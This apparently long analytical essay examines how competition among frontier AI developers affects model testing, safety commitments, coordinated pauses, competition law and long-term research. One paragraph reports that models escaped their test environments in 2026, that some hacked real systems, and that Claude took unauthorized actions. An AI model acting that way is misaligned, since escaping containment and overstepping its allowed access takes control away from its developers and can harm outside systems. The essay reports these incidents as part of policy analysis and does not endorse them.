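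Some later models also reverse the finding that secrecy makes a race safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance and a disaster would hurt both. The firms can race forever when the risk is low but not when it is high, and they find it harder to keep to a slower pace when their capabilities are hidden from each other. Secrecy is safer in *Racing to the Precipice* because teams choose only once and have no agreement to monitor. When firms choose repeatedly, each can hold back for as long as it sees the other doing the same.

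In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people competing against an opponent chose between safe and unsafe development. They were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to the opponent's earlier choices. The experimenters built the trade-off between safety and speed into the game, so the results show how people react to it, not how large it is at an AI company. Some safety work may put a developer at little or no competitive disadvantage, because customers also want models that follow instructions and don't delete their files.

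### How long developers test their models

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from several months previously. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some people testing o3 had less than a week. Former employees also criticised OpenAI for testing earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released.

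OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that the versions it tested were basically identical to the final ones. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI published the same month, describes a growing set of automated tests that can "keep up with this faster cadence" of model improvements, so the company was open about fitting its tests to its release schedule.

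Whether faster tests are worse depends on what they need to find. A computer can run thousands of known biology questions overnight, but it can't easily discover a danger that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI still uses what it calls "deep dives", such as expert attempts to misuse a model or trials in a biology laboratory. But its *Preparedness Framework* lets an internal safety group decide that a model doesn't need a deep dive if its automated scores stay below set levels. If the tester's account of GPT-4 was right, a week-long test would probably miss some dangers.

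Developers also sometimes published safety documentation late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but published its model card, which describes the model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. Google said the March version was experimental. Customers began using the model before they could check whether it had been tested, though a late document doesn't prove that a company skipped its tests. OpenAI published no equivalent document for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

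Evidence from 2026 is less direct, because it concerns how companies organise testing more than how long they spend on it. In October 2024, Anthropic had already moved its comprehensive assessments from every three months to every six, or sooner after a large enough gain in capability. It said the shorter interval had made teams test often instead of thoroughly. Since February 2026 it has published a *risk report*, its fullest assessment of its models, every three to six months. Its flagship models came out more often than that, so some were on sale for weeks or months before a risk report covered them. Anthropic also publishes a separate document about each model, but aims to make the risk reports more thorough.

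Anthropic's outside testers now have much better access than OpenAI's did in early 2025. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture have people inside Anthropic with "employee-like access" to its models. They can follow a model while Anthropic is still developing it, which should matter more than a few extra days of testing at the end.

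Testing can be dangerous. In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their test environments, and some hacked real systems. More time in the same environments would not have helped. Anthropic paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Its product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security targets before returning to its old work. OpenAI also slowed some training and releases, but neither company stopped entirely. Competitive pressure evidently didn't prevent them from slowing down after serious incidents, though it may have more influence when nothing has gone wrong yet.

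### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI "could adjust" the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the rival did and find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

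OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards achieve less when a dangerous alternative is available. If a criminal can get instructions for a cyberattack from another company's model, they may just use that model when ChatGPT refuses. The safeguards would then inconvenience OpenAI's legitimate customers without preventing many attacks.

This reasoning can go wrong when several developers use it. Suppose an unsafe model already helps 1,000 attackers, and OpenAI's weaker safeguards would help another 30. OpenAI might not consider a 3% increase meaningful. If five other developers made the same judgement and each helped another 30 attackers, the six together would raise the total by 18%. OpenAI must stay more protective than its rival, which limits how far it can weaken its safeguards, but if the rival is very careless, OpenAI could still weaken them a lot.

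Rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions even when the company doesn't invoke the clause. OpenAI's safety group also considers the risk from similar models that other companies have already released when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had found that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in the framework. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It released GPT-6 Astra 16 days after the announcement.

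### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally."

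Anthropic called this a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

A simple calculation shows how much the total risk can depend on other developers. Suppose each of four developers has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 7.8%. If Anthropic halved its own risk to 1%, the total would fall to 6.8%. If one rival's risk rose to 10%, the total would be 15.3%, and halving Anthropic's risk would lower it only to 14.4%. Anthropic can't make the industry safe alone, but halving its own risk lowers the total by nearly a percentage point in both cases. The argument against pausing therefore also depends on the premise that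 the good Anthropic does by staying at the frontier outweighs the harm from its models and its influence on the race.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) describes how the company's remaining commitments depend on rivals. These commitments concern "highly capable" models, broadly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or that come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

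| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay until it does |
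| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for the situation that best fits the current market, in which several developers are close together and at least one takes fewer precautions. In April, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. It would therefore be using its own judgement when it had the most to lose by waiting. The policy also requires it to assess competitors' unpublished models and safeguards, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to do so.

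### The six-week delay of November 2026

Anthropic then did more than its policy required. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay will last at least six weeks.

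Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters for detecting misuse were not good enough, and limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company is moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security, on top of dozens it had already moved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next.

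These steps are evidence against the view that competition makes unilateral caution impossible. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from Anthropic's share-sale filing that, apart from hosting outside evaluators, the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened, though there were also rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found ways to break encryption.

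The pretraining delay may still do little to postpone dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours pausing AI research. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

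If Anthropic alone delays a training run by six weeks, dangerous capabilities may arrive less than six weeks later than they otherwise would. Its staff can use the time to run experiments and improve their methods, so the run may start later but produce a better model. Competitors also keep working. Suppose Anthropic would reach some dangerous capability on day 300 and its closest rival on day 310. If Anthropic lost the full 42 days, the rival would get there first, and the world would gain ten days. If continued research made up for most of the delay and Anthropic lost only five days, the world would gain five. If the rival was already ahead, the world would gain nothing. If both companies lost 42 days, the world would gain 42.

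Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That is consistent with Lifland's estimate. A six-week delay can take away half of a developer's lead, while the capability still arrives at almost the same time from another developer.

Repeated delays have a larger effect than a single delay. Lifland estimates that waiting 14 days before using each new model for research, while AI takes over research, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The group projects that this would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, under the generous assumption that it covered every improvement from January 2027. These estimates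 are all medians of very wide ranges.

An estimate of days gained also leaves out much of what Anthropic wanted from the delay. If six weeks of work stops a thief from copying the model, or makes the model less likely to act against its users, that benefit doesn't depend on when rivals finish their own models.

### Joint commitments

Suppose two developers could each test for another six weeks. Waiting would cost each one $10 million in lost time but save it an expected $30 million in accidents, so each would gain $20 million if both waited. A developer that waited alone would also lose $50 million of business to the other, leaving it $30 million worse off. If one developer were sure that the other would wait, it could make $50 million by releasing its model immediately, instead of $20 million by waiting. Both would gain from an agreement to wait but would be tempted to break it, so somebody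 has to check that they keep to it.

Discussing the slowdowns of summer 2026, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions by individual companies.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a step towards verification. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before the standards are set. The commitments are voluntary, and an audit doesn't by itself slow a company down. But audits could give each company better evidence of what the others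 are doing, which Anthropic would need to apply its conditional commitments.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security covers more countries but requires less. Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts could help quickly, since one company's warning about an escaped model can help others avoid the same mistake. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, so the agreement could not be expected to stop a race.

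*Coordinated Pausing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a scheme in which developers stop certain work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities and resume once it meets safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions, ranging from public pressure to a legal requirement. In one of them, several developers hire a single auditor and all pause if any of their models fails. A developer whose model fails then doesn't fall behind the others, so it has less reason to hide the result. But the others might resent stopping for a competitor's mistake, and a company that was behind could use the pause to catch up.

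Curi notes that any such deal would also have to satisfy the companies' leading researchers, who have already complicated Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon. Many employees have called for pacing, so a strict agreement could be easier to reach than a weak one.

### Competition law

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. If rivals agreed to delay their models, customers would have to wait for better products, and a court might treat the agreement much like one to restrict output. Good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a professional body barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it assumed that competition itself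 was dangerous.

The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. If they report incidents to each other or hire the same auditor, each can still set its own prices and release dates, so this is fairly easy to defend. A private agreement among the leading developers to stop training is much riskier, especially if they have to exchange release plans to make it work. They could ask the Justice Department for its view beforehand, or Congress could exempt them. Neither the accord nor the Paris Call, as reported, involves a joint pause, so competition law is probably not why they have remained weak.

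A pause required by law would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing among themselves. Amodei prefers this route. CyberScoop reports he wants legislation that could let a federal centre for AI standards decide when a training pause is needed.

### Researchers, customers, insurers and courts

Competition can also reward safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's good practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since developers compete hard for researchers, but Amodei obviously stands to benefit from this account.

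He also accepts that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, and that leading speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by leading, Anthropic draws rivals into two races at once, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He argues that this is a bad trade if the best practices are still inadequate. According to The State of AI, Jacob Coxon, who joined Anthropic for its reputation and later resigned in protest, said its safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving.

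Customers can punish carelessness they discover. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers share a market in proportion to their speed, but one that skips precautions earns nothing if it is caught. Suppose the market is worth $100 million, precautions cost $5 million and skipping them doubles a developer's speed. Against a careful rival, a careful developer would get half the market and earn $45 million after paying for precautions. A careless one would get two-thirds and earn $67 million if it wasn't caught. The developer therefore does better by being careful if the chance of being caught exceeds about 33%. The calculation leaves out any large prize for finishing first, which would make speed more attractive.

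Businesses that let agents use their systems have good reason to look for such carelessness. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says a safety failure could hurt investors through lost trust among business customers, legal liability, tighter regulation and higher security costs. But customers mainly care about harm to themselves, so a company that buys a programming agent has little reason to pay more for a model that refuses to help strangers design a weapon.

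Insurers and courts can make developers pay for harm to other people. If an insurer charges $50 million a year to cover a developer with weak safeguards and $20 million to cover one with strong safeguards, the second saves $30 million a year that it can spend on testing. But insurers need data on past losses to set such prices, and they have little for frontier models. Courts are limited by what a developer can pay. A developer worth $200 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could pay at most a fifth of it, so even with perfect enforcement it would take too little care to prevent the worst accidents. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law and add regulation, because he doesn't think liability alone can ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees.

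## What happens to long-term research

*Long-term research* is work whose results are late, uncertain or easy for others to copy. Convolutional neural networks, which analyse images by looking for the same small patterns everywhere in them, had all three properties. Yann LeCun developed them after joining Bell Labs in 1988. In the mid-1990s banks began reading cheques with his system, which at one point handled 10% to 20% of all cheques in the United States, according to Fortune (2025). In 2012 three researchers in Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a much larger network of this kind. Technology companies, most of which had not funded the original research, then began bidding for people who could build more.

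Competition may affect some kinds of long-term research more than others. Basic science explains how things such as proteins, numbers and neural networks work. Research on new approaches looks for ways to build AI other than enlarging today's language models, and a developer can keep a successful one secret for a while. Long-term safety research aims to keep future models under control. It includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network when it produces an answer. Economic theory predicts that companies will neglect work they can't profit from before others copy it. This applies most to basic science, because anyone can use a published explanation.

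### The decline of company science before AI

Large American companies were publishing less science long before the AI boom. After the Second World War, the laboratories of companies such as AT&T, IBM and Xerox produced the transistor, the laser and the first computer with a graphical interface. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi matched 452,297 scientific articles to more than 4,000 listed companies that did research and held at least one patent between 1980 and 2006. The average number of papers per publishing company fell by about 60%, while the average number of patents doubled.

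Part of the fall came from newer companies that published little. But companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s also cut back by about 25% a decade, from an average of 19 papers a year to about 14 ten years later. Between 1992 and 2006, IBM's annual count of papers fell from 1,212 to 602, while its annual count of patents rose from 853 to 3,626. Across all the companies, papers in the most influential journals fell by about a third, while papers in the least influential ones hardly changed.

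Companies may have published less because research brought them fewer benefits, because it cost more, or because they had become more secretive. Arora and colleagues used share prices to compare the first two explanations. A company's existing science should gain value if new research becomes more expensive, because it would cost more to replace, and lose value if research brings fewer benefits. For companies with established research programmes, the stock-market value associated with one paper fell from about $900,000 in the 1980s to $295,000 by the end of the 1990s, while the value of patents did not fall. This suggests that companies were getting less benefit from doing science themselves.

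Secrecy does not explain the pattern well either. If companies still valued research but had stopped publishing it, they should have kept paying extra for firms with strong scientific records. Arora and colleagues studied 26,884 acquisitions and found that this premium had almost disappeared in the later years, though only 836 of the acquired firms had published anything.

Science was still useful to companies, since their patents cited scientific papers at least as often as before, and the papers cited were no older. But companies seem to have relied more on science done by others. From the 1980s, universities and start-ups offered more inventions for sale, so a large company could buy an idea after someone else had taken the risk of looking for it. Arora and colleagues think that tougher competition, narrower businesses and impatient investors may also have contributed, but they did not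 test these causes. They cite two studies of competition from Chinese imports, which found that companies facing more of it patented more in Europe but less in the United States.

AI developers can't rely on universities in the same way, because they are hiring the professors and most universities can't afford large experiments. If AI companies published fewer papers, they could be doing less research, hiding more of it, or both. Secrecy is a likelier explanation for AI than for older industries. Competitors could rarely have used a basic physics paper from 1990 within a year, but the transformer paper that Google researchers published in 2017 gave every rival the basis of its current models.

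### Publication and basic research at Google and Meta

By April 2025, Google DeepMind had a six-month embargo on some papers and required researchers to get several approvals before publishing. Former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the company was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or make Gemini look weak beside OpenAI's models (*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). DeepMind replied that it was still committed to advancing research but had to balance this with its commercial interests. It says it still publishes hundreds of papers a year (TipRanks, *Google's DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition*).

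A six-month embargo lasts about as long as a typical lead, so rivals may have found an equivalent method by the time a paper appears. Other scientists lose only those six months, because the result still becomes public. They lose more when managers never approve a paper, and outsiders can't count those cases. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs an AI start-up, doubts that DeepMind would release a project as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. But AlphaFold is useful mainly to biologists, so the rules may restrict work on language models much more than projects like it.

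In 2022 DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, behind only Meta and the rest of Google, according to figures quoted by Sifted. The same count for 2026 would show how much DeepMind's influence on open research has changed, but papers take years to collect citations.

Google has since brought DeepMind closer to the rest of the company. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google missed three release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro and that engineers blamed a failure to prioritize coding. One engineer said Google usually responded to poor performance with "a huge reorg, a reallocation of compute and priorities". After Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control in August 2026, his successor began reporting directly to Google's chief executive and did not become chief executive of DeepMind.

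Some DeepMind staff see this as a loss of independence, but Google says DeepMind will keep its research autonomy and Hassabis will concentrate on science and long-term strategy. A chairman without product deadlines could protect slow projects, but only if he still influences who gets compute. Another engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time to catch up with rivals, which leaves little time for research that isn't urgent.

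The evidence is stronger at Meta. Mark Zuckerberg and LeCun founded its basic research group, FAIR, in December 2013 to advance AI "through open research for the benefit of all". By April 2025, people had told Fortune (2025) that FAIR got less compute than the generative AI teams. Meta would not comment on how it divides its compute. It also changed the rules for publishing FAIR's research, which annoyed members of the group (Huang and Weinberg, *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*).

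In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including jobs at FAIR. Alexandr Wang, who runs the division, told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to make a decision, according to Fortune (2025). R&D World reported that just under 3,000 employees remained, so the division lost about one in six. Meta also cut product and infrastructure teams, and outsiders can't tell whether basic research lost more than its share without knowing how many of the 600 worked at FAIR. A month later, news emerged that LeCun, FAIR's best-known scientist, planned to leave and start his own company. FAIR also faced new limits on what it could publish within a year of these losses.

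### OpenAI's disputed priorities

OpenAI moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT, according to ten current and former employees cited in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Researchers apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said executives often rejected requests from researchers who didn't work on language models, or granted too little compute to test an idea.

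Jerry Tworek, who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 after seven years. He wanted to study continual learning, a model's ability to learn new things without forgetting old ones. People close to him said OpenAI's leaders refused his requests for more compute and staff. Others familiar with the dispute said the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought the company's existing kind of model was more promising. A laboratory without competitors would also have to turn down some projects, but one former employee described a "cut-throat race" to have the best model every quarter, which makes an unproven approach harder to justify.

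Some of the complaints had little to do with long-term research. The teams that built OpenAI's image and video generators also felt neglected, but they were working on products. The economist Tom Cunningham left for a different reason. He suggested that OpenAI had moved from impartial research towards work that promoted the company.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said that long-term, foundational research still took up most of the company's compute and investment, and that hundreds of projects were exploring questions beyond any single product. Chen and his critics could both be right. Suppose OpenAI spends 60% of its compute on foundational research, with 57% going to better ways of training language models and 3% to other foundational work. Chen's statement would be true, but researchers with different ideas would have to compete for the 3%.

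Investors may not object to this focus. Jenny Xiao, a venture capitalist who used to work at OpenAI, thinks the company's advantage over competitors has shifted from its research to the habits of ChatGPT's users. If she is right, OpenAI can fall slightly behind on research without losing that advantage, but it also has less to gain from an original discovery than from keeping those users happy.

### Professors who join companies

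If companies stop doing open research, universities could take it over, but many of their AI researchers are leaving. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, used employment records from 2001 to 2021 to follow 42,000 people in the United States who had published mainly on AI. By 2019, 68% of them worked outside universities, up from 48% in 2001. The share of university AI researchers who left each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s and early 2020s. At the lower rate, about 20% of a group would leave within ten years, and at the higher rate about 29%.

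Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who moved to industry with similar researchers who moved between universities. Three years after the move, those in industry published about 65% fewer papers a year relative to the comparison group. They also obtained over six times as many patents, though from a low base, since their chance of obtaining any patent in a year rose by only six percentage points. Akcigit and colleagues suggest that this shift may bring products to market faster while spreading less knowledge. If so, competition for researchers would help users now but somewhat hinder later research.

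The data end before ChatGPT's release, and most of the 42,000 people never worked for a frontier developer. Total open research can grow even if each person who leaves publishes less, because the field has expanded. Industry employed an average of about 7,500 AI researchers in the first decade of the data and 18,000 in the second.

Universities may be losing the people whose research matters most. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier cite a model based on nearly seven million papers in an essay first published in *Nature* in February 2026 and reproduced by Schneier on Security. The model estimated that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry in the following year as ten-year veterans with average citations. If a veteran's chance was 0.05%, the younger researcher's was 5%. The ratio compares two extreme groups, so it is weak evidence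 of how many researchers leave overall.

The estimate comes from *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025), which also found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved to industry. An earlier study, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, 2021), found that their citations rose at first and then declined the longer they stayed. Companies may hire people at the height of their success, so some decline would be likely anyway. Citations also can't measure original work that a company keeps secret.

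More professors left universities for AI companies in 2026. In *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张 summarises a July report by The Information that names four, including Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who both went to Meta. One of Koyejo's doctoral students had built Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, warned that such departures weaken Western open models, which she considers the main alternative to Chinese ones.

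Students also lose teachers. If a professor who trains one doctoral student a year leaves 20 years before retirement, and the university can't fill the post, the university will train 20 fewer researchers. Nur Ahmed, who studies industry's role in AI, made the same point to MIT Sloan and added that companies' benchmarks increasingly shape what academics work on. About 70% of new AI doctoral graduates now go straight into industry, according to work by Ahmed and others cited in *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025). The paper also describes studies showing that AI research has narrowed to fewer tasks and methods.

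People who spend time in industry can bring useful knowledge back. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described an ideal cycle in which professors learn from industry and then return to teach. He expects most colleagues now on leave at AI companies to stay there, because it is hard to give up so much compute and return to students who have very little. A professor can also hold university and company posts at the same time. Academics who spoke to Fortune (2025) disagreed about whether such arrangements are becoming rarer.

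Some company jobs turn out to be short. Koyejo, Li and Dawn Song of Berkeley had founded the AI safety start-up Virtue AI. Meta hired them and others from the company in early summer 2026 but had let the team go by October. A Meta spokesman said the arrangement had not worked out as planned (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). He blamed a clash of working styles and said Meta was continuing its safety research (전, 2026, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*). Three months is far too short to complete a long-term project, and the professors had interrupted their other work to join.

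### Why companies still publish

Publishing helps a company recruit. Sanders and Schneier cite research showing that scientists accept salaries roughly 20% lower for industry jobs that let them publish than for similar jobs that don't. Suppose a developer employs 500 researchers who would each want $1 million a year to work without publishing. If it lets them publish, it can pay them $800,000 each and save $100 million a year. But if its best model earns an extra $10 million a week until rivals match it, losing ten weeks of lead a year through publication would cancel the saving. The developer therefore loses least by publishing research that doesn't help rivals build a better model.

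AI companies are clearly still paying for some basic research in interpretability, the study of how models work, even though competitors can use the published findings for free. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published in November 2026, found that a single neuron in a network rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. A month earlier, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. Both findings challenge the standard view that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Companies also have commercial reasons to do this research, because a developer that understands its model can find faults more easily, and Goodfire's findings advertise its expertise.

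AI companies have also produced major results in pure mathematics, which they can hardly sell. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central problems in analysis. OpenAI published it eight days after finding it, along with a version that a computer can check. Mathematicians can build on the result without paying OpenAI.

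A proof like this meets part of the definition of long-term research, because others can copy it at once and success was uncertain, but it need not take the company long. OpenAI builds models that reason well because customers want them, and it can apply the same models to mathematics. The extra cost may be small compared with that of a separate mathematics department. If AI shortens other projects from years to months, companies could finish more of them before a rival catches up.

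Companies also gain prestige by solving famous problems. In September 2026, a month before that proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating those problems as a benchmark. They see solving a problem as only a proxy for understanding it.

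This objection matters for what companies choose to fund. Suppose a company could solve two problems for $5 million each. Solving the famous one would bring it $50 million worth of publicity, while solving the other, which is obscure but more useful to mathematicians, would bring $1 million worth. The company solves only the famous one. It also has little reason to pay someone to spend a year simplifying the proof and explaining why it works, because the publicity comes when it announces the result. Mathematicians can still do that work themselves, and they now have a correct proof to start from.

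Concern for their reputation can also discourage companies from publishing unflattering results. Cunningham complained of this at OpenAI, and DeepMind was reportedly reluctant to expose Gemini's weaknesses. University researchers have no product to protect, so when they leave academia, independent criticism of AI may suffer more than research that makes a company look good.

### Laboratories without products

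Investors have funded some long-range AI research directly. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, and by spring 2025 it had reportedly raised about $3 billion. Thinking Machines also raised its $2 billion before releasing a product.

Competition makes established developers more cautious, but it may encourage newcomers to bet on unusual approaches. Suppose a fifth company would have to spend $25 billion to match four rivals that use the same methods, and would then win a fifth of a $100 billion market. It would earn $20 billion in revenue and lose $5 billion overall. If it instead spent $1 billion on a different approach with a 5% chance of winning the whole market, its expected revenue would be $5 billion and its expected profit $4 billion.

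Getting enough compute to test the approach is difficult. The new laboratories don't have access to vast computing clusters, as Fortune reported when staff left Thinking Machines for OpenAI. Even established developers complain that they lack the data-centre capacity for "bluesky research". Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion would have covered Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure for about four weeks in the third quarter of 2026. That may be enough for a small team to test an idea that works with little compute, but an idea that works only at large scale might look like a failure in small tests.

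A new laboratory also has to keep its people for years, which Thinking Machines failed to do. An established developer that hires the team could assign the researchers to its next product. Arora and colleagues found something similar in the later years of their data, when scientists published less after a larger company acquired their firm.

### Which work shrinks and which grows

Open basic research at the large companies is the work most likely to have shrunk. Meta is the clearest case, and Google has at least made publication harder. Competition is a plausible cause of both changes. DeepMind's scientists say the publication rules protect its lead, but Meta's cuts are harder to attribute because a company with an overstaffed division might have made them anyway. Research that brings publicity or helps recruit staff, such as work on mathematics and interpretability, has held up much better.

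Research on new approaches appears to be moving from established developers to start-ups. Tworek and LeCun both left large companies to pursue their own ideas. Their departures could increase the variety of approaches if the two researchers can get enough compute, or reduce it if their new projects are too small to succeed. The outcome will not be clear for several years.

Safety work seems to have gained staff, at least at Anthropic, which moved well over 100 people to safety and security in 2026. Much of what they do is urgent work on current models rather than long-term research. Departures are poor evidence of a decline, because people leave for many reasons. Nolan reports, for example, that Alex Turner resigned from DeepMind's safety team over Google's contract with the Pentagon.

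The most important missing figure is how much compute each developer gives to projects that will not affect its next few models. Anthropic's accounts separate research from serving customers, but they don't separate long-term research from work on the next training run. The amount of long-term research could also rise while its share falls. If a developer triples its research compute and cuts the long-term share from 20% to 10%, it gives 50% more compute to long-term research than before. Its scientists could then be right to complain that the company had lost interest in their work, even though it was spending more on that work than ever.
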